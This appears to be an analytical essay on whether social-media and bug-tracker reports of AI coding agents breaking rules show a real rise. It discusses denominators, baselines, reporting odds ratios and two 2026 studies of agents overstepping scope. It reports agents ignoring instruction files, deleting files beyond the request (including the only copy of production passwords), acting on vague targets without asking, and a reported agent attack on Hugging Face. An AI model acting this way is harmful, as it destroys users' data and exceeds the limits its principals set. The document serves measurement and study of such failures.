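The researchers compared the first 32 days of their data with the last 32. As baselines for the same days, they also counted posts on the theme, meaning everything the first model had kept, and posts that mentioned AI together with a negative reaction.

| | October 12 to November 12, 2025 | February 9 to March 12, 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
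| Posts on the theme | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Negative posts about AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

The baselines make it unlikely that reported incidents rose only because people on X were complaining more about AI in general, or because a change at X made the search return more posts of every kind. Either should have raised all three counts by similar amounts, but the share of theme posts that qualified as incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.60%.

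A regression in the paper's appendix roughly estimates how much of the growth the baselines explain. Reported incidents grew by about 47% a month over the whole period. Controlling for the daily numbers of both kinds of post lowered the daily growth coefficient from 0.013 to 0.008, which is about 27% a month. General discussion therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the trend. The remaining growth would still amount to a 2.6-fold rise over the four months between the midpoints of the two periods.

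Chance is a very poor explanation for the difference in daily counts (p-value about 5 in a trillion), but the statistical tests cannot show whether worse behaviour or more use caused it.

Much of the increase also came late, around February, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models suited to agent work. The 88 days between the two periods had 314 incidents, or 3.6 a day, whereas steady growth from 2 a day to 10 would have produced about 420. OpenClaw appeared only in November 2025, so people can hardly have posted about it in the first period. A new product adds sessions, and its early users may be unusually keen to post about it, as patients and doctors are with a newly launched drug.

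Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the rise in reports could reflect a greater tendency for agents to misbehave, more agents in use, heavier use of each one, or changes in how people report. They say their method can't reliably track changes in that tendency, because that would require the number of interactions in which a model could have misbehaved and didn't. They are more confident about prevalence, the number of incidents that occur, and suggest that their data can indicate whether it is rising or falling. This weaker claim still assumes that users notice and post about the same share of incidents from month to month.

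### How more use can produce the same rise

In this invented example, agents break rules at the same rate in both months, and users are no more likely to notice or post about violations in the second month.

| Invented figures | First month | Last month |
|---|---|---|
| Developers using agents | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Sessions per developer | 4 | 10 |
| Sessions (S) | 2,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Incidents, at 0.3% of sessions (r) | 6,000 | 30,000 |
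| Incidents users notice, at one in two (d) | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Posts with clear evidence, at one in fifty (p) | 60 | 300 |

The number of developers only doubles. The rest of the rise comes from each developer running more sessions. Ben Vanik, for example, rapidly increased the number of sessions he ran in parallel that March. This kind of growth is easy to overlook because companies tend to announce how many users they have.

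The baselines would not reveal this. Suppose that 1,500 of the first month's 30,000 theme posts came from people using agents, and the other 28,500 came from people joking, worrying or complaining about chatbots. If posts from agent users grew fivefold with their sessions, to 7,500, and the others grew by half, to 42,750, the total would be 50,250, or 1.7 times the first month's total, as in the study. Because most of the posts would have nothing to do with agents, the total would grow slowly whether agents were getting worse or developers were just using them more.

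The same 300 posts could appear even if agents' behaviour had improved. If sessions rose tenfold and the rate of misbehaviour halved, the last row would be unchanged. This is plausible because the logs that Tang and colleagues studied show fewer objections per message over time.

Counts may also have risen because posts contain better evidence. A post needs a transcript to count, so a user who starts posting whole terminal sessions instead of describing them adds to the total even if the agent hasn't changed. But to explain all of the rise that the baselines don't, better evidence would have to make a theme post about three times as likely to pass the threshold in March as in October. That seems too large a change in how users post evidence over five months. Growth in agent use is more likely to be the main cause, given how many agent products appeared in the period, but without a measure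 of use nobody can say how much of the rise it explains.

### How others read the figures

The coverage soon dropped the distinction between reports and incidents. Slashdot's *Number of AI Chatbots Ignoring Human Instructions Increasing, Study Says* quotes the Guardian's summary that the study had "charted a five-fold rise in misbehavior". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and filed the study itself as one, under the title *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Anyone who uses the monitor's entries to check whether incidents are rising will therefore count this study as an incident.

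An expert quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, expected "hyperbolic marketing" to lead more people to use these systems for riskier purposes. That would increase incidents even if the models stayed the same.

The fullest criticism is by Bordoloi, a journalist who writes for the technology site Sify. He divides the 698 incidents by the roughly 180,000 posts that passed the first model, gets 0.39%, and concludes that AI systems showed no scheming 99.61% of the time. This treats posts as if they were interactions. The scoring model rejected the other posts as too weak, too ordinary or off the subject, so they don't represent sessions in which an agent behaved well. Like the headlines he objects to, his percentage doesn't account for the total number of interactions.

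His other points are better. He notes that all the posts come from users who chose to share something odd, and proposes examining the ordinary chats of a random sample of, say, 100 users. This would work better for common behaviours than for rare ones. If each user ran 50 sessions, the sample would contain 5,000. At the rates in Tang and colleagues' logs, those would include roughly 1,500 broken constraints but only two or three cases of hard-to-reverse damage.

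Bordoloi also argues that the word "scheming" implies intent, when the agent may have misunderstood an instruction, lost track of the context or had unclear permissions. The researchers concede that the line between being bad at following instructions and pursuing other goals is blurred. This matters a great deal for their study but much less for a count of rule violations, because an agent that edits a generated file its instruction file told it to leave alone has broken the rule whether it forgot the rule or disregarded it.

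### The fall after March and the rise in July

At the end of August the observatory released newer totals through the Guardian. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) gives more than 300 cases for July, almost twice June's number, and Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 for 2026 so far. An anonymous news digest, Daily News' *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives more exact figures of 306 for July, up 93.67% on June, and 1,664 in all. The digest is a weak source, but its numbers are consistent with the rounder ones, and a June total of 158 gives the same percentage to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the percentage were invented.

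| Period | Incidents | Incidents per day |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 to November 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| November 13 to February 8 | 314 | 3.6 |
| February 9 to March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | about 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |

Whether July looks like a sharp deterioration depends on the comparison period, because its count was almost double June's but flat compared with the five weeks to March 12. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) and an entry in the OECD's monitor, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), both describe a record. July may have been the highest calendar month, since the 319 incidents in the earlier five weeks were spread over parts of February and March, but its daily rate was no higher than in late winter. These comparisons assume that the observatory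 kept the same keywords, scoring model and threshold. The press does not seem to have reported any later monthly total.

The daily count of reports roughly halved between mid-March and June. Developers are very unlikely to have halved their use of agents in those months, when thousands of popular projects were adding instruction files, so something else must have lowered the count. Agents may have behaved better, users may have tired of posting about familiar faults, or the observatory may have changed its method. If such a change can halve the count in three months, a doubling in one month doesn't need a dramatic explanation either.

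The July jump is too large to be chance. Counts of this size would typically vary by 20 to 30 between two months, and these differed by 148. It also seems improbable that agent use doubled in a single month. A fault in a widely used product could have caused the jump, like the faults Anthropic confirmed after earlier waves of complaints.

Publicity could also explain the rise in reports. OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and news of the attack began to spread that month. *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian retelling of the Guardian's article, links the new figures to growing concern about how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had behaved in tests that summer. A developer who had just read about rogue agents would be more likely to see an agent overstepping its instructions as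 an incident, take a screenshot and post it. Daily counts would help to test this, because a rise due to publicity should follow the news by a day or two and then fade.

The AI Incident Database, a public archive that draws mostly on news reports, offers little help in showing whether violations are rising. It added 148 new incidents from May to July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), or about 49 a month, compared with an average of 232 a month at the observatory in June and July. The database adds incidents after they happen, so its count for a given month also depends on how quickly its editors work. And because it relies on the news, its count would rise with the same publicity that might have prompted the posts on X.

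### Which usage figures could serve as a denominator

To turn the observatory's series into a rate, somebody would have to divide it by a measure of agent use over the same months. Several such measures exist or could exist, and each has a flaw:

- **Vendors' own records** would be best. Anthropic's report on Claude Code covers October 2025 to April 2026, almost the same months as the study. It describes the sessions Anthropic analysed, though, and a denominator would need the total for each month. The number of tool calls would be better than the number of sessions, because sessions have been getting longer.
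- **Commits on GitHub that list an agent as co-author** have dates and name the product, and anyone can count the public ones. They leave out private code, work that the developer threw away, and users who remove the co-author line.
- **Downloads of the command-line tools** from public package registries are available by day, but automated builds and updates inflate them.
- **Instruction files** in public projects are the measure most closely tied to rules. Zarzycki's census gives an idea of how fast their number is growing. A file can sit unused for months, however, or govern a thousand sessions a day.

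Whether the incident rate rises or falls could depend on which measure of use the incidents are divided by. In the invented example, incidents rose fivefold, from 60 to 300. If co-authored commits had grown fourfold over the same months, incidents per commit would have risen by 25%. If downloads had grown eightfold, incidents per download would have fallen by nearly 40%. Anyone who publishes such a rate should therefore give it for two or three measures of use. If the trend rises on one measure and falls on another, it is not yet established.

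A better baseline than the two in the study would be the number of posts on X that show a screenshot of an agent's session, whatever happens in it. Developers post many of these because the agent did something impressive or funny. Their number would rise with agent use and with the habit of posting screenshots, two of the main alternatives to worse behaviour as an explanation for rising reports. If reported incidents still grew much faster than these posts, worse behaviour would be a considerably more plausible cause, though news coverage that made people look for faults could produce the same pattern.

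## Whether reports can rank models and tools

Developers who report that an agent broke a rule often blame a particular model or tool. Some say it breaks rules more often than its rivals, and others say its latest version is worse than the one before.

Model rankings on Cursor's forum contradict each other, even though one person can try several companies' models in the same harness. In *Models ignore user rules and project rules*, a bug report on a June 2025 build, a user claimed that Claude 4 Sonnet used the rules every time, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored them "all the time". In *Cursor ignoring .cursorrules*, a member of Cursor's staff gave roughly the opposite ranking. After checking that the rules were in the context, they blamed the way models follow them, "especially Sonnet", and suggested Gemini and GPT. Another user added that Cursor's own model, Composer,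 ignored the file completely. Both rankings could be right, since they may concern different versions of Sonnet. In *Cursor Does Not Respect Rules*, a user who had put the same rules in about five places saw every model ignore some of them, though Claude did better than most.

The best-known claim about a version is in the issue Stella Laurenzo filed in the Claude Code tracker on April 2, 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that by April 16 users had been complaining for weeks that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. The Reddit user quoted by Tessl and some Codex users made the same kind of claim that spring. One developer wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches* that GPT-5.4 had suddenly become much harder to control and that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026,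 worked properly again.

The developer who posted the lint complaint on Cursor's forum took back a ranking of the models. A staff member had agreed that Claude tends not to follow rules properly, but the developer had seen the same fault with GPT-5 and Grok Code. This is good evidence that the fault was not limited to Claude, but it doesn't show that the three models broke the rules equally often, since the developer gave no counts.

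### Why the number of complaints can't settle the matter

Some products have far more users than others, as in the invented example of Tools A and B. Tang and colleagues collected 6,648 command-line sessions from Claude Code, 517 from Codex and 39 from Gemini CLI. These sessions come from developers who publish their logs, but use in the wider market may be nearly as uneven.

Logs do not fully solve this problem. Tang and colleagues couldn't compare models because most of their logs don't record the model. A comparison of tools would have been misleading because they counted a failure only when the developer objected in a later message. The median Codex session had one user message, so at least half of the Codex sessions had no later message in which to object, while the median Claude Code session had five user messages. Codex would therefore look more obedient even if the two agents behaved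 identically.

Failure rates also differ between projects. In the same logs, a session had a 51.9% chance of containing a failure if the previous session contained one, compared with 33.6% if it didn't. Failures therefore cluster in certain repositories, perhaps because of hard tasks or badly written rules. If one tool is popular for that kind of project, complaints about it will reflect the projects as well as the agent.

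Each vendor's tracker mostly collects complaints about the vendor's own product. On Google's developer forum, the complaints are usually about Gemini. *Antigravity GEMINI models are completely useless in the past 1-2 weeks*, from early 2026, describes Gemini 3 Pro ignoring even the simplest global rules in Google's Antigravity, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed them in the same program. A reply in *Agent not follow hard constraint* also says that Gemini ignores its instructions more than Claude does. Claude would therefore look obedient to someone who read only that forum and disobedient to someone who read only Anthropic's tracker. Some complaints also never reach the trackers because users send them through private channels. According to OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Codex gained a `/feedback` command like Claude Code's in version 0.50, the day after the company announced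 its investigation into the tool's quality.

Many reports also fail to identify the model. The form that the lint complaint used, in August 2025, had no field for it. Cursor's form later asked which model the user had used, but the answers can be hard to count:

- In *Cursor ignores project rules*, from a build of October 30, 2025, the answer is "Composer 1, Claude-sonnet-4.5". Counting the report for both models doubles it, and leaving it out loses a complaint that may be valid for both.
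- In *Auto mode doesn't pay attention to rules*, from a build of March 27, 2026, the answer is "Auto, Composer 2". In Auto mode Cursor chooses the model, so the user may not know which one broke the rule.
- In *AGENTS.md not read in worktree agents* (2026), the answer is Codex 5.3, but the model did nothing wrong. Cursor loaded AGENTS.md for ordinary local agents and failed to load it for agents working in a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository.

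The last case is a harness defect, but a count by model would attribute it to OpenAI. Before September 2026, such a count could also have recorded Claude as breaking rules in an AGENTS.md that Claude Code had never loaded.

Even a report that names the model correctly may leave out the harness version and settings. During the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code, the harness changed several times while the model was still called Opus 4.6, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause of one of the faults. Axios reports that Anthropic also changed Claude Code's default reasoning level when Opus 4.7 came out, so a user who found the new version better or worse at following rules may have been seeing the effect of either change. OpenAI's plan for investigating Codex included moving all employees to the setup that customers used and auditing feature flags, which turn a change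 on for some users and not others.

### The reporting odds ratio

Drug regulators have a standard calculation for databases that lack a denominator. It compares the mix of reports about two products instead of their number. For coding agents, let *a* be the number of rule complaints about Tool X and *b* the number of all other complaints about it. Let *c* and *d* be the same two numbers for Tool Y. The reporting odds ratio is

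ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc.

A ratio above 1 means that rule complaints make up a larger share of X's reports than of Y's. According to *Metabolic Disturbances Associated with Beta-Blocker Therapy*, a study of heart drugs, the European Medicines Agency recommends this method for EudraVigilance, its database of suspected side effects.

As with the MHRA's weekly score, the number of users cancels out. In the earlier formula, a = S × r × d × p (this d is the chance of noticing, not the count *d* above). The other complaints follow the same pattern, with the rate of other faults, f, in place of the violation rate r. Dividing *a* by *b* removes S, the number of sessions. It also removes any general readiness to post, provided that it affects both kinds of complaint equally. What remains is approximately

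ROR ≈ (r/f for Tool X) / (r/f for Tool Y).

So the ratio measures how often a tool breaks rules relative to how often it does anything else wrong. It equals the ratio of the two tools' violation rates only if they have other faults at the same rate, which there is no reason to expect.

Suppose Tool X and Tool Y have the same number of sessions, their users post equally often, and their agents break rules at the same rate. Each tool gets 100 rule complaints. But X crashes, garbles the terminal and fails to log in more often than Y, so it gets 900 other complaints while Y gets 300.

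| Invented figures | Rule complaints | Other complaints | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 100 | 900 | 0.11 |
| Tool Y | 100 | 300 | 0.33 |

The ratio is 0.11/0.33, or 0.33. X appears three times better at following rules, but only because it has more unrelated bugs. If its developers fixed the bugs behind 600 of the unrelated complaints, the ratio would rise to 1, although X would follow rules as often as before.

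More data would not help. *Comparative Reporting Patterns of Rabeprazole and Other Proton Pump Inhibitors in EudraVigilance*, which compares stomach-acid drugs directly with one another, gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)].

For the invented tools, this interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.45. It accounts only for chance, but the error here comes from X's other bugs, so a narrow interval entirely below 1 would look more convincing in a chart than it should.

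Comparisons between versions have the same weakness. If Y's next version still gets 100 rule complaints but its other complaints fall from 300 to 100, the odds that a complaint is about rules rise from 0.33 to 1. The odds ratio of 3 suggests that rule-following has become much worse, even though the only change is that everything else works better.

The effect appears in the logs that Tang and colleagues studied. The share of constraint violations was higher in command-line tools than in editors, with an odds ratio of about 2.1, but developers objected to such violations less often per message in command-line tools.

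Publicity can distort the ratio just as badly. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists it among the influences on reporting. If a viral post raised X's rule complaints from 100 to 500 within a week and left its other complaints unchanged, the ratio would rise from 0.33 to 1.67, and X would rank as the worse tool instead of the better one.

Researchers who use the method on drugs acknowledge its limits for comparing them. *Comparative Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Selected Cardiotoxicity Signals Associated with Doxorubicin and Epirubicin*, which compares two cancer drugs, uses the ratio to detect signals, not to measure comparative risk. *QT-related adverse events with ondansetron and olanzapine* compares each drug with the whole database instead of directly with the other. It treats a difference between the results as indirect evidence at most,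 partly because doctors prescribe the drugs to different patients. Developers likewise choose different agents for different jobs.

Some of the precautions in these studies would improve counts of agent complaints. The cancer-drug study used only reports from health professionals and calculated no ratio from fewer than five reports of a reaction. Counts of agent complaints could similarly include only those that quote the rule and name the version. The stomach-drug study found that some drugs had more reports with no stated seriousness, so it also calculated the serious share among the reports that did state it. Anyone ranking models could also do a calculation using only the reports that name the model, though this assumes that incomplete reports resemble complete ones. Calculating the ratio twice, once against crashes and once against, say, login problems, would be another useful check.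 If the two ratios differ on which tool is worse, neither deserves much trust.

### Tests that change the model and the harness separately

In two studies from 2026, experimenters ran the same tasks with one model in several harnesses and with several models in one harness, a comparison users can rarely make. Both studies tested whether agents stay within the scope of a request, not whether they follow instruction files, so their percentages aren't rates of rule violation. They are still useful here because they show how much of an agent's behavior is due to the model.

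*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers about 7,500 runs with four products and six models. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, some project files and an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. An overeager agent deletes the passwords along with the junk. The researchers turned off permission prompts, logged the agent's commands and file edits, and used fixed rules to decide whether it had crossed a limit.

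The researchers first tested how much the wording of the request mattered. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a block of text setting out the scope of the user's consent. With the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the agent overstepped in none of the 76 runs with the block and in 13 (17.1%) without it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the block and 15.8% without it. An agent's apparent caution can thus depend heavily on one paragraph in the prompt, and people who post complaints write very different prompts.

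The size of that effect is uncertain. When the researchers reran the version without the block using another random seed, the rate for a third model, MiniMax-M2.7, was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied four other features, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs when the prompt stated no limits and 11.8% when it stated them explicitly. That 2.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

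The main set gives the comparison of models and harnesses:

| Share of runs in which the agent overstepped | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of the three models in Claude Code and the best in Codex CLI, though its lead over MiniMax-M2.7 there could be due to chance. Changing the model within Claude Code moved the rate by up to 15.9 points, while moving Sonnet 4.6 from one harness to another changed it by up to 26.6. A Claude Code user who complained about Sonnet and an OpenHands user who praised it could both be right. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to the way it stops to ask before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than the other three harnesses,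 so its low rates didn't come from doing less.

The paper gives 500 runs for the combination behind the 27.7%, but most of them seem to be missing. It reports 14 critical hits in all and says that 8.8% of the runs set off at least one critical trap, which is possible only if there were about 160 runs or fewer. With 160 runs, the 15.9-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, so it would probably hold unless the missing scenarios were easier than the rest. Sonnet's lapses in Claude Code also look milder on the paper's severity scale, at about four points per overeager run compared with six for GLM-4.6. Ranking the models by average harm per lapse would reverse their order.

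The kind of task can also reverse a ranking. In a repeat of the experiment, OpenHands overstepped in 2.3% of all runs and Claude Code in 12.4%. On requests to clean up files, however, OpenHands overstepped in 20% and Claude Code in 8%. There were few cleanup runs, so their exact figures are unreliable, but a developer who mostly asked for cleanups might reasonably have preferred Claude Code. Human reviewers also rejected the "overeager" label on 6 of 25 runs that the fixed rules had flagged. Nearly all these errors came from one type of scenario, in which Claude Code triggered the rule 73% of the time and OpenHands never did. Without that type, Claude Code's overall rate would still be about 10.5%.

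In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vague instructions for operating software, such as a request to delete "the old" branch when several branches could qualify. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks (2,208 prompts), varying how clearly each version stated the action, its target and how far the damage could spread. They ran every prompt with five combinations of model and harness, again with confirmation turned off, and compared the state of the system before and after each run.

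Their headline is that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one limit. That is the share of runs in which the agent acted at all. Over all runs, including those where it asked a question or stopped, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, and the choice of denominator changes the ranking:

| Harness and model | Agent acted | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs where it acted | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
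| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

DeepSeek-v4 overstepped at the highest rate across all runs, but tied for the lowest rate among runs where the agent acted. Its overall rate was so high because it almost never stopped to ask. Users who want an agent to work without interrupting them might complain more about Haiku 4.5, which asked a question in about two in five runs.

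In Ji and colleagues' tests, the harness hardly affected the overall rate of overstepping. Haiku 4.5 scored 27.0% and 27.9% in two harnesses, and Codex-5.1-mini 32.6% and 32.2%, whereas changing the model inside OpenCode changed the rate by 18 points. Qu and colleagues had found that the harness mattered more. The difference may come from the harnesses chosen, since nearly all of the large effects in Qu and colleagues' study involve OpenHands or the questionable Claude Code figure. In that study too, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI gave almost identical results with GLM-4.6. Ji and colleagues did find that the harness affected what an agent did instead of acting. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a dry run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a tool for it, but they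 didn't test this.

Their results also explain why one agent might draw more alarming complaints than another that behaves the same way. Agents that acted changed the wrong thing in 9.6% of runs when the instruction identified the target precisely, and in 75.1% when the target was vaguest. The danger of an action barely affected whether agents took it, with rates of 65.5% for contained operations and 64.0% for shared or production systems. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on work such as sorting issues, but in 77.2% on infrastructure settings. A tool popular with people who run servers would therefore produce more dramatic posts than one popular with people who build websites.

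Both studies cover models that vendors have since replaced. Neither includes a Claude 5 model or GPT-6 Astra, so their rankings probably don't carry over to current versions.

### Comparisons that reports can support

Reports are most informative when the comparison stays within one product and the same group of users. If complaints about Codex on OpenAI's forum tripled within a few days, while the forum's users and their projects stayed much the same, either Codex or the attention it was getting probably changed. A fault is more likely if the reports share a detail that publicity would not produce. For example, complaints concentrated in resumed sessions would have been better evidence of Claude Code's caching bug in spring 2026 than a larger number of general complaints.

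Such a change still doesn't identify the cause. The developer who switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in Codex listed a regression, a routing issue and a change in the model's behaviour as possible causes. The developer also wrote that the workflow had stayed the same, but described "now" working very strictly, with a backup, one change at a time and an approval before each patch. If the strict routine began around the time of the switch, it could explain some of the improvement.

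Chance alone can produce the same story. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of sessions and 100,000 developers each run ten sessions a week. About 7,000 of them will have three or more violations in a given week, compared with an average of one. Many will feel that the agent has suddenly become worse, and some will switch models. Their next week will probably be better whether or not they switch, but those who do will credit the new model. A few posts about a sudden decline would therefore appear in any week, and only a rise above the usual number suggests a real change.

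A report can also compare models directly if one person used them on the same project with the same rules. The Antigravity user compared Gemini 3 Pro and Opus this way, and the lint complaint's author compared three models. These reports suggest which differences are worth testing, but their authors know which model they are using and seldom record the sessions that went well. The reports can't show that one model breaks rules more often across other people's projects. Public counts also can't show how much two products differ, or whether the difference comes from the model or the harness.

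The worktree report shows that a single user can find the likely source of a failure with a proper comparison. The user put an instruction in AGENTS.md to greet the developer in a quirky way, asked a worktree agent to count the lines of code, and compared it with a local agent. Only the type of session differed, so the missing greeting suggested that the harness was the cause. Very few attempts were enough because the difference was nearly all or nothing.

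Two models are harder to tell apart when both mostly follow a rule. A developer would need about 200 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 10% and 20%, but only about a dozen with each for rates of 5% and 50%. A developer who says that one model ignores the rules constantly and another hardly ever does may well have noticed a real difference, at least on that project. But ordinary use can't show that a new version is slightly worse than the last.
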